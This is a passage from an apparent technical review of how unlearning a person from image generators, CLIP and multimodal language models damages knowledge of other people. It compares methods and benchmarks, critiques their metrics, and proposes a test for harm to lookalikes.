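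| Melania Trump, CARE | 21.90 | 6.33 | 4.06 | – | 6.85 | 4.38 |

CARE removed all three targets more thoroughly, and it disturbed the bystanders less in 11 of 12 comparisons. The improvement was largest for Tom Cruise, whose FID more than halved when Lee or Monroe was the target. Both methods disturb bystanders far less than MACE, which retrains parts of the model and gave the bystanders FIDs of 71 to 76 when it removed Monroe.

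When AdaVD removed Monroe, the amount that other people's pictures changed did not follow their resemblance to her. Pictures of Lee and Cruise changed more than those of Melania Trump and Anne Hathaway. This suggests that facial similarity has limited influence when a model receives only names. The evidence is weak, though, because FID reflects every change to a picture, including the background, and pictures of some people may vary more to begin with.

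A low FID also does not guarantee that the images still show the right subject. After CARE removed Snoopy, SpongeBob's FID was lower than under AdaVD (7.42 against 8.56), but his CLIP score had dropped from 27.30 to 22.74, half as far as Snoopy's. AdaVD left it at 27.25. The drop disappeared when Upman and colleagues removed Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, so it may be a fluke, and no celebrity showed a similar drop.

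Surprisingly, anchors related to Bruce Lee worsened both the forgetting of Lee and the preservation of Cruise. Lee's CLIP score was 22.88 and Cruise's FID was 9.98, compared with 17.19 and 6.53 for the standard anchors. An anchor close to the target shares some of what makes the target recognisable, so protecting the anchor also protects the target. Local Teacher Distillation worked best with the nearest neighbours, but it uses them to estimate new answers, not to block directions. Cruise was the only bystander in this test, and the related anchors may have helped people who resemble Lee more than Cruise does.

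Like activation steering, CARE does not change the weights, so the target is still in the model. *TEA* (2026) permanently changes the text encoder. A celebrity classifier recognised 89.8% of the retained celebrities' pictures before any erasure, 89.7% after one person was erased and 82.6% after ten were. GLoCE, which adds a separate module for each target and activates it only for matching image features, hardly affected the retained celebrities but left 5.2% of the erased ones recognisable.

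Prompts that name two people resemble the group photographs in VCUBench. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) used such prompts to remove one celebrity while keeping the other. Most of the existing methods it tested either altered the whole picture or failed to suppress the target.

### Replacing one face with another

Arc2Face generates portraits from a face, without a name. A face-recognition network, ArcFace, turns a photograph into an embedding of 512 numbers that is similar for different photographs of the same person. Arc2Face pads this embedding with zeros and substitutes it for one token in a fixed prompt, "photo of a person". The remaining steps are the same as in Stable Diffusion. Unlearning one person can therefore damage portraits of other people only through the face, or through something the embedding reveals about it, such as age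 or sex.

*PIU* (Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026) retrained parts of Arc2Face to draw a substitute whenever it received the target's face. Without a term to preserve other people, portraits of them also drifted towards the substitute. The average cosine similarity between a retained person's portraits and their own embedding fell from 0.73 to 0.23, while similarity to the substitute reached 0.40. A preservation term kept these figures at 0.71 and 0.02. Collateral damage therefore does not depend on names, and without protection it can affect people in general.

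Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, asked how similar the substitute should be. Tok took 30 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, choosing those whose three nearest neighbours in ArcFace's representations were closest. Each became the target in a group with these three neighbours and three random people. A small adapter, trained separately for each target, changes the embedding x before Arc2Face receives it:

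x′ = normalize(x + U(Dx))

D reduces the 512 numbers to 8, and U expands them again. Training pulls the target's embedding towards one of the three neighbours and holds everyone else's in place. Tok then generated portraits and counted a portrait as a match for a person if that person was the closest in the group and the similarity passed a fixed threshold. The percentages are averages over the 30 groups.

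| Substitute | Similarity to target | Groups with no trace of target | Portraits still matching target | Substitute's own portraits matched | All three neighbours | Random people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.87 | 9 of 30 | 51.9% | 53.9% | 79.8% | 97.9% |
| Random neighbour | 0.55 | 20 of 30 | 25.8% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 97.9% |
| Middle neighbour | 0.34 | 28 of 30 | 2.6% | 92.2% | 79.8% | 97.8% |
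| Least similar neighbour | 0.29 | 30 of 30 | 0.0% | 94.3% | 79.9% | 97.9% |

Redirecting to the nearest neighbour failed because the new face was still similar enough to pass as the target. A second recognition network gave almost the same results. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues had also avoided close substitutes, settling on a similarity of about 0.2.

Tok's further claim that the nearest neighbour's own portraits suffer most when it serves as the substitute seems wrong. The three neighbours average about 80% in every row, as do the figures 53.9%, 92.2% and 94.3%. This would happen if each neighbour scored the same whichever one served as the substitute. The nearest neighbour was probably already hard to tell from the target before the edit. Without scores for the unedited model, even the gap between neighbours and random people cannot count as collateral forgetting.

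Some of these neighbours may actually be the target under another label. On a related set of photographs, Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that substitutes with a similarity of 0.4 or 0.5 could be the same person as the target. Tok's nearest neighbours averaged 0.87, far above the middle ones at 0.34. The redirected portraits matched the target about 52% of the time and the substitute about 48%, much as they would if both labels belonged to one person. Mislabelled photographs could therefore explain part of the failure, though the advice to check the distance still holds.

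When the substitute was the neighbour least similar to the target, 710 of 720 attempts to generate the target produced the neighbour's face. Anyone trying to misuse the target's likeness would get another real person's instead, so Tok recommends using synthetic faces or people who have consented as substitutes.

### Locating identity with face swaps

Other generators take a photograph of a person and a text prompt, and draw that person in a new scene. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, unlearn people from one of these, FastComposer, by changing only its CLIP image encoder. To find the parts of the representation that carry identity, they replace the face in the target's photograph with another person's and leave the rest unchanged. The dimensions that differ most between the representations of the two photographs should reflect identity.

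IREU selects the top 40% of dimensions and trains the encoder to turn the target's photograph into

z + α × m × (z − s)

where m is 1 for the selected dimensions and 0 for the others, and α is 100. A selected dimension with values of 0.50 before the swap and 0.48 after it would move to 2.50. A second loss keeps the representations of other people's photographs unchanged.

Shi and colleagues compared IREU with a baseline that pushes the target's whole representation away from its original position. They measured how similar the generated faces were before and after unlearning five people. For other people, the similarity was 0.78 with IREU and 0.20 with the baseline. For the targets, it was 0.23 with IREU and 0.13 with the baseline. IREU also preserved more of the composition and texture in pictures of other people, with a structural similarity of 0.91 against the baseline's 0.70, where 1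 means identical. They then moved the encoder into a second generator, PhotoMaker, without further training, and other people's faces kept a similarity of 0.84.

The baseline forgot somewhat more, and its loss, like that of gradient ascent, keeps improving as the distance grows. IREU's advantage may therefore come partly from having a fixed endpoint. But selecting only some dimensions also helps, because the pictures got worse as Shi and colleagues increased the share selected.

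The swaps separate a face from its surroundings, but not from other people's faces. When Shi and colleagues swapped in different faces, the selected sets of dimensions overlapped by 70% on average, compared with 40% expected by chance. Across 1,000 swapped pairs, large differences also occurred more often in certain dimensions. Other people's identities probably depend on many of the same dimensions, so the second loss has to protect those identities. The results do not show how well it protects lookalikes.

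### Erasing "young woman" from CLIP

CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and scores the match by their cosine similarity. To use it as a classifier, researchers write a description of each category and choose the category whose description best matches the image. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, using "a photo of a young woman" and the equivalents for old women, young men and old men. They then tried to make CLIP forget young women.

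None of the three methods retrains the model. Prompt erasure sets the text representation for young women to zero. Prompt reweighting does the same and also adds part of the original representation to the other three descriptions. The refusal vector method finds the direction from the average retained image to the average image of a young woman and removes it from every image and text representation. The table gives the change in accuracy on CelebA, in percentage points, for the smallest of three CLIP models.

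| Method | Young women | Old women | Young men | Old men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt erasure | −98.8 | +71.2 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Prompt reweighting | −98.8 | +70.0 | −14.1 | +28.8 |
| Refusal vector | −34.5 | +0.1 | −29.9 | −34.5 |

Before prompt erasure, CLIP labelled only about 26% of old women correctly, mostly because it scored "young woman" higher. With that label removed, it labelled 97% of them correctly, but it also labelled most young women as old. Prompt erasure does not change the image encoder, so CLIP has neither learned nor forgotten anything about faces. Haruna and colleagues describe the result as bias moving from one group to another, which accurately describes the classifier's labels.

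The refusal vector is more informative about collateral damage because it changes the image representations. When young women were the target, men lost around 30 points or more and old women lost nothing. Closeness to the target alone does not explain this, because the average representation of old women has a cosine of 0.945 with that of young women, compared with 0.885 for young men. The two larger CLIP models showed the same pattern.

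This is likely because about 80% of the retained photographs show men, so the removed direction mostly represents the difference between men and women. Removing it makes men harder to identify as men. This explanation is compatible with the geometric account, in which damage depends on how strongly a retained example uses the direction that changes, and the nearest group isn't necessarily the one that uses it most.

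### A single layer of CLIP

Removing one person is a much narrower task. In 2024, before most of this work, Cai, Tan and Asif did it in CLIP by changing a single layer. Their method, single layer unlearning gradient (SLUG), calculates the gradients of a forget loss and a retain loss once. It selects layers where the forget gradient is large relative to the weights but points in a different direction from the retain gradient. It then moves one layer along the forget gradient and searches for the step size that removes the target with the least harm.

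CLIP's accuracy on the target fell from 73.1% to zero, while accuracy on other celebrities fell by only 3 points, to 58.3%, less than half the loss from gradient ascent at its gentler setting. Much of the benefit came from choosing the layer carefully. In an ablation on five targets, accuracy on other celebrities was 52.9% with a random layer, 53.7% when every layer changed and 42.0% when the layer was chosen by the size of the forget gradient alone. Because these are averages, we can't tell from them whether the 3-point loss fell mainly on people who resembled the target.

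### What carries over to models that answer questions

The results for image encoders transfer most directly, because LLaVA-1.5 contains a CLIP encoder. After Cai, Tan and Asif applied SLUG to LLaVA-1.5, it named the target in 2.8% of pictures, down from 99.5%, on average over ten people, but it also had the losses in perception described earlier. IREU's encoder might work in LLaVA too, but Shi and colleagues tested only generators, and LLaVA uses a higher-resolution version of CLIP that would need its own edit.

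Stable Diffusion takes a name as input, whereas a model that identifies a photograph has to produce the name, so unlearning one person would have to harm others who share their name in a different way. Gradient ascent on the answer "John Wayne" makes "John" less likely as the start of an answer, which could make John Lennon harder to name even if the model still recognises his face. Researchers could check this with existing benchmarks by separating retained people who share a name with a target from those who do not. AUVIC might already help people who share a target's name, because it chooses whom to protect by name similarity.

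Substitution can affect people other than the target in both kinds of model. Arc2Face drew other people with the substitute's features when nothing protected them, and LLaVA mixed up retained people after AIM's edit. Using a false name or an average representation avoids assigning the target's face to a particular real person, but does not by itself stop retained people from drifting towards the same replacement.

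CARE's calculation does not transfer directly to LLaVA, which has no separate cross-attention layers for the prompt. More importantly, these generators and CLIP classifiers are not tested on biographical facts. Even if an edited generator still draws Tom Cruise perfectly, a language decoder edited in the same way might no longer give his profession or birthplace correctly.

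## Whether the tests measure collateral forgetting

Most of the evidence on collateral forgetting comes from retention scores, which average how well a model answers questions about the people it should still know. A good average may hide severe forgetting of a few people, or may only mean that the model has not forgotten the target. The score may also be low because the model has stopped answering in the expected form, even though it still has the facts.

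### What an average hides

Average accuracy on retained people does not show whether forgetting is concentrated in a few of them or spread across all of them. Removing 10% of the fictitious people in MLLMU-Bench leaves 450. If a model knew everything about those 450, and unlearning destroyed all its knowledge of ten who resemble the targets but left the other 440 untouched, retained accuracy would fall from 100% to 97.8%. It would fall by the same amount if the model forgot one fact in 45 about each retained person.

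Real tests are less sensitive, because models start with lower scores and can guess. When *CUSE* removed 10% of the people from LLaVA-1.5-7B, multiple-choice accuracy on the 450 retained people fell from 60.9% to 59.9%. A model that has completely forgotten someone can still get about 25% of the questions about them right by guessing, so forgetting one person lowers the average by (60.9 − 25)/450, or 0.08 points. The one-point fall could be due to chance, slight forgetting of everyone or complete forgetting of about a dozen people.

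In the couch experiment from *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, a small average shortfall hid a far larger one on the retained couches.

Targeted questions have exposed similar gaps in text models. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) tested a model after the removal of hazardous biological knowledge. Its scores on standard benchmarks changed only modestly, but its average score on targeted probes fell from 7.848 to 4.495. Probes designed to find weak points can't measure the typical loss, but they show how much a standard benchmark can miss.

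*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) builds such probes from the forget set. It takes patterns from the answers to be forgotten, such as "fill A with B", applies them to harmless topics and filters out anything that the forget set would reveal. It then measures how often the model refuses and how good its other answers are. Its forget set consists of unsafe answers, but the same approach could work for people. For example, if many answers about the targets contain "was born in", researchers could ask where the retained people were born.

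### Models that barely learned the people

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, question whether models learn about the fictitious people in the first place. They fine-tuned models on MLLMU-Bench and on FIUBench, another benchmark of fictitious faces and profiles. The models rarely reproduced key facts, such as a name or job, exactly.

To look for knowledge that the answers might hide, they gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the words "The name of the person in the image is" and recorded the probability of each token in the correct name. Their first summary measure, inverse perplexity, is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a name whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 30%. The second averages only the least likely tokens, which separates real memory from a partly lucky guess.

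| Fine-tuned on | Inverse perplexity | Least likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FIUBench | 4.25% | 0.05% |
| MLLMU-Bench | 9.76% | 0.41% |
| ReMem | 33.65% | 7.33% |

Kwon and colleagues built the ReMem benchmark to correct the problem. For comparison, they tested the original LLaVA on 20 real public figures, and it assigned clearly higher probabilities to their names than the FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench models assigned to fictitious names.

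Causal tracing gave a similar result. Restoring the activations of particular layers brought back the correct name for public figures. The effects were weak or scattered for the people in FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench, but strong in the early layers of the model trained on ReMem.

This evidence concerns names, and a model might give someone's profession correctly without being able to name them. How well a model learns its targets also depends on the training. Ko and colleagues did find a clear band of layers for faces in their own fine-tuned LLaVA, which answered 72% of picture questions about its MLLMU-Bench targets correctly before unlearning. Poor learning is therefore a risk with MLLMU-Bench, but the risk varies between studies.

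Kwon and colleagues attribute the poor learning to too few examples and too many indirect questions, which ask about "the person in this image" instead of naming the person. When they trained models on between 20 and 200 questions about a single person, recall improved with the number of questions. Perplexity generally fell up to 160 questions but jumped at 180, a sign of overfitting. They also varied the share of training questions that named the person. Performance on both kinds of question was best when that share was 70%.

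ReMem applies these findings to 20 fictitious people, with 100 images and 100 questions for each. After training on it, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the exact facts in 91.5% of cases, up from 13.3%. The figure was 81.3% with new photographs and question templates.

Kwon and colleagues then removed 20% of the people. The table gives the share of answers with the exact facts, along with two broader measures. MMBench tests general picture understanding, and the original LLaVA scored 71.3 on it.

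| Method (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | Targets, named | Retained people, named | Retained people, picture only | ROUGE-L, retained and named | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.1% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 89.1 | 69.6 |
| Gradient difference | 28.6% | 74.6% | 69.6% | 96.0 | 70.7 |
| KL penalty | 27.1% | 56.7% | 51.8% | 89.1 | 70.2 |
| Refusal by preference training | 42.1% | 71.4% | 63.4% | 93.1 | 69.7 |
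| NPO | 21.8% | 50.5% | 45.1% | 87.7 | 68.7 |

After NPO, the model gave the exact facts for only about half of the questions about retained people. Yet its ROUGE-L score was 87.7, because most of the wording was right, and its MMBench score fell by less than 3 points. Those two measures alone would therefore miss most of the damage. Under all five methods, the loss was greater when the model had to recognise the person from the picture.

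ReMem has only 16 retained people after this removal, so completely forgetting one of them would lower the score by more than 6 points. This makes severe harm to one person easier to see, but a target may have no close lookalike in such a small group, and the results do not separate neighbours from the rest.

Kwon and colleagues also propose a measure called exposure, which ranks the true answer among all the values of that attribute in the dataset:

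exposure = 100 × (number of values − rank) / (number of values − 1)

A score of 100 means the model ranks the true answer as the most likely, and 0 means it ranks it as the least likely. After unlearning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored between 50.6 and 57.2. Kwon and colleagues treat scores in this range as a warning that the forgetting may be superficial. But a model never trained on data about the target would score about 50 on average, so a score near 50 is close to what correct removal should produce. The 13-billion-parameter model's scores of 63 and 66 after refusal training are better evidence that some knowledge of the target remains.

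### What this means for results on MLLMU-Bench

If a model's accuracy on retained people is close to guessing before unlearning, a test can show only a small drop. In the original MLLMU-Bench test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, that accuracy started only 21.1 points above guessing, so the 7.0 points lost under gradient ascent were a third of the model's apparent knowledge of these people.

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) provides further evidence of poor learning. The researchers released a common framework for comparing unlearning methods and used it to test ten of them on MLLMU-Bench, removing 10% of the people. They also built a retrained reference. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on picture questions before any unlearning.

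| Questions about | Model trained on everyone | Model trained on retained people only |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| Targets, held-out test | 27.4% | 40.4% |
| Retained people | 36.7% | 41.5% |
| Celebrities | 29.9% | 50.9% |

Training on the targets raised accuracy on them by only 2 points. On the held-out test, the model that had not been trained on them scored 13 points higher than the one that had. A test with these results can hardly show whether unlearning worked.

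The model before unlearning and the retrained reference differ by 21 points in accuracy on celebrities, although neither learned about celebrities during fine-tuning. The gap probably comes from differences between the two training runs, and it is larger than much of the damage that studies attribute to unlearning. Whether a method appears to help or harm can therefore depend on which model is the baseline. After MIP-Editor, which edits chains of influential neurons, accuracy on celebrities was 45.6%, almost 16 points above the model before unlearning but 5 points below the retrained reference.

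MLLMU-Bench can still reveal a large failure, such as a model that repeats one word. But differences of a few points between methods mean little unless the study repeats the training several times and shows that its model had learned the people well. It is hard to predict which way poor learning biases the results, because weakly learned facts may also be easier to erase, as with the objects that Stable Diffusion already drew badly.

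### A compromised CLIP and a clean one

*SALMUBench* (Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez, 2026) avoids fine-tuning by training two CLIP models from scratch. It trains the Clean model on about 400 million image-caption pairs, and the Compromised model on the same pairs plus 60,000 that link portraits of 774 fictitious people to private facts, such as a phone number, job or blood type.

Unlearning starts from the Compromised model. The forget set contains every fact about roughly a quarter of the people and half the facts about another half of the people. The rest of the private data forms two held-out sets, one covering other people and one containing the remaining facts about people who are only partly in the forget set. Unlearning methods may not train on either held-out set, so nothing specifically protects these people and facts from being forgotten.

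The table gives the average cosine similarity between portraits and their captions, and accuracy on ordinary photographs from ImageNet. A selective method would lower the first column to the Clean model's level and leave the next two columns at 0.321.

| Model or method | Removed facts | Other people | Other facts about the same people | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 63.8% |
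| Clean | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 63.3% |
| Generic captions | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 62.9% |
| VLUnlearn | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 63.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 63.0% |
| CLIPErase | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 63.4% |

None of these methods was selective. People outside the forget set lost almost exactly as much similarity as the people in it, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed. Selvas-Sala and colleagues link this collateral forgetting to methods that push similarity for the removed facts below the Clean model's 0.142. But VLUnlearn, which pushes the embeddings of removed images and captions apart, kept similarity well above that level and still affected all three groups equally.

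The results also do not show greater damage closer to the target. Other facts about a partly removed person were damaged no more than facts about other people. The methods seem to have weakened all captions that link a portrait to a private fact. This fits the view that the training signal is too broad better than the view that damage increases with similarity to the target. The results do not settle what happens to lookalikes, because the held-out people were chosen at random. A face-recognition model gave pictures of different people an average similarity of 0.10, compared with 0.66 for pictures of the same person.

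Similarity can also fall without a loss of knowledge. If every caption's similarity to a portrait falls equally, the correct caption still ranks first. Selvas-Sala and colleagues measured retrieval only for the removed facts, so the effect on other people's rankings is unknown. The Compromised model had not learned the faces very well, since it matched a portrait to the right name only 8.4% of the time.

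The Clean model is a suitable reference for the removed facts but not for the held-out people, because it never saw their private facts. A strict measurement of collateral forgetting would require a third model, trained on everything except the forget set. Selvas-Sala and colleagues instead compare the held-out scores with the Compromised model's.

One useful control was to apply four of the methods to the Clean model, which has nothing to forget, so any change is a side effect. Gradient ascent lowered the similarity for the held-out people from 0.143 to −0.116, and a method that directly minimises similarity lowered it to −0.369. Using generic captions barely changed it.

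### Low damage because the target remains

A method that does nothing causes no collateral forgetting. Retention scores therefore need to be read alongside a thorough test of what the model still knows about the target. Sun and colleagues built IDUnlearn-Bench, published in September 2026, for this purpose. It teaches models about 60 fictitious people through direct questions, then tests them with 4,860 probes of four kinds:

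- Attribute access asks for a fact, given the person's name, face or fingerprint.
- Identity access asks who a fact, document or image belongs to.
- Identity binding asks whether two pieces of evidence belong to the same person.
- Identity reconstruction combines clues, such as a relationship and a second person's name.

Sun and colleagues used the method from *MMUnlearner* to unlearn five people from two Qwen3-VL models, changing only the language weights that matter most to the targets. The table shows the results.

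| Share of questions answered correctly | 8B: before | 8B: after | 4B: before | 4B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute access, targets | 98.57% | 14.29% | 98.57% | 44.76% |
| Attribute access, retained people | 100% | 64.03% | 100% | 93.68% |
| Identity access, targets | 70.00% | 20.00% | 70.00% | 49.09% |
| Identity access, retained people | 73.14% | 58.76% | 72.81% | 69.50% |
| Reconstruction, targets | 71.11% | 33.33% | 71.11% | 75.56% |
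| Reconstruction, retained people | 73.94% | 69.90% | 71.92% | 66.26% |

On the 4B model, attribute access for retained people fell by 6 points instead of 36. The result looks far better by that measure alone, but the model still answered almost half of the attribute questions about the targets, compared with about 10% for a 4B model that had never learned about them. It also answered slightly more reconstruction questions about the targets than before unlearning.

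A second comparison on the 4B model suggests that collateral forgetting depends more on how thoroughly the model forgets the targets than on how many targets there are. When Sun and colleagues removed one person instead of five, attribute access fell further for both the target (to 23.81%) and the retained people (to 68.64%). The 2B model showed the same pattern.

The trade-off varies by model. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version of the method that changes only vision weights reduced attribute access to 25.71% for the targets and kept it at 93.90% for retained people. By contrast, a method called R2MU reduced the 8B model's attribute access to 8.57% for the targets but also to 8.23% for everyone else, about where it had been before the model learned about any of them.

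Testing only one route can make forgetting look more complete than it is. Of the targets' attributes that the 2B model could recover before the language-side edit, it could still recover 24.64% from a name, 55.07% from a face and 40.58% from a fingerprint. It could recover 71.01% through at least one of the three routes.

Some of these successes may be guesses. Across the valid runs of the method, at least one route recovered the target's gender every time and the target's medication 98.67% of the time, but the ID number only 30.67% of the time. For 41 of the 60 people, the correct answer about medication is "None", so a model can answer correctly without retaining anything about the target. Unique facts like ID numbers are better evidence of what the model retains.

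The binding scores are also hard to interpret, because the correct answer is always yes. On the 2B model, the language-side edit raised the score for the targets from 42.5% to 92.5%, which Sun and colleagues interpret as an increased privacy risk. But the score for the retained people also rose, from 34.1% to 73.6%, so the model may just have become more likely to answer yes. On the 8B model, the score rose for the targets and fell for the retained people. A general tendency to say yes would not explain that difference, but there were only 40 binding questions about the targets.

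### Ranking ten methods

Open-MMUnlearning combines many tests into one ranking, based on the average of three scores. Forget quality covers what the model still reveals about the targets. Model utility covers retained people, celebrities and general picture questions. Robustness covers attempts to recover or detect the removed data.

| Model or method | Forget quality | Model utility | Robustness | Overall |
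|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Retrained reference | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| Gradient difference | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 |

Gradient difference and MIP-Editor tie for first place, ahead of the retrained reference, which is correct by definition. They can outrank it because forget quality mostly rises as answers about the targets get worse, even when those answers are already worse than those of a model that never saw the targets. Gradient ascent has the highest robustness because it left a model that could barely answer anything, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose each method's best settings using the same questions they report results on, so small differences in the ranking are unreliable.

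After unlearning with gradient difference, multiple-choice accuracy on picture questions about retained people fell from 36.74% to 0.85%. This measure makes up only 1/72 of the overall score, so the drop lowers that score by only about 0.005.

Yet the multiple-choice accuracy of 0.85% probably overstates the damage. It is far below chance, and the same model's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about retained people rose from 8.04% to 15.63%. The model had probably stopped choosing an option in the expected format, so its multiple-choice accuracy of 4.08% on the targets may also exaggerate the forgetting. As with ViKeR, scores can also rise without any new knowledge. After MANU pruned neurons, ROUGE-L on retained people rose from 0.231 to 0.430.

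Chen and colleagues also tested 13 of the measures. They trained one group of LLaVA-1.5-7B models with the target data and another without it, then calculated how often each measure would correctly tell apart two models picked at random, one from each group. Random guessing would score 0.5. Multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.604 and fill-in-the-blank accuracy 0.626, which confirms that they are weak evidence of what a model knows. ROUGE-L scored 0.870, BLEU 0.910 and the probability of the correct answer 0.924. A test that compares the model's answer probabilities with those of a retrained reference scored highest, at 0.991.

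When they also considered whether a measure's result held up after compressing the model or briefly retraining it on the target, BLEU ranked first overall and ROUGE-L second. Their high rankings may depend on how closely the models' wording matches the reference answers. More importantly, all 13 scores come from the forget set. A measure that can detect whether a model has learned about a target may still miss the loss of facts about someone else, as ROUGE-L did on ReMem.

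### A test for harm to neighbours

A better test would first check, separately for each person, that the model can answer newly worded questions about them from new photographs. Researchers would also retrain several reference models to see how much scores vary without collateral forgetting.

To measure collateral forgetting, researchers would choose the neighbours before unlearning, with separate groups for people who look like the target, people with similar biographies and people with the same first name. This is easier with fictitious people than with celebrities, because researchers can pair similar faces with unrelated biographies and similar biographies with unrelated faces. They can then separate the effect of a similar face from that of a similar biography, which the experiment with Trump and Biden could not do. Each neighbour would need a control, someone unlike the target about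 whom the model answered questions equally well before unlearning. Half of each group should stay out of the retain set, so that the test also covers people whom the provider did not think to protect.

For each person, the damage is the retrained reference's accuracy minus the unlearned model's. The extra harm to neighbours is then

average damage to neighbours − average damage to controls

Suppose the reference model answers 90% of questions correctly in both groups, and the unlearned model answers 60% correctly for neighbours and 88% for controls. The damage is 30 points for neighbours and 2 for controls, so the extra harm is 28 points. If both groups fell to 60%, the extra harm would be zero, but the damage would still be 30 points. Researchers should therefore report both the damage and the extra harm, as well as the share of people about whom the model lost most of its facts. In the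 example with 450 people, the score for the ten neighbours would fall from 100% to zero.

The questions should cover naming the person, recalling facts from a picture, recalling facts from a name and describing what is visible. Researchers should score answers by whether the fact is right, and use the probability of the correct answer to check for models that have only changed their style. They would compare the damage at equal levels of forgetting, as in the proposed test of encoder and decoder edits, here measuring forgetting through all the routes in IDUnlearn-Bench and against the retrained reference. Applying each method to a model that never learned about the target, as Selvas-Sala and colleagues did, would reveal harm unrelated to forgetting.

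Testing one target is not enough to estimate collateral forgetting, because answers about the same person tend to fail together. Twenty questions about each of ten neighbours are closer to ten independent observations than to two hundred. With 30 targets and ten different neighbours for each, an estimate that a fifth of neighbours had lost most of their facts would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points if the neighbours were independent, and somewhat more if neighbours of the same target tended to lose facts together.
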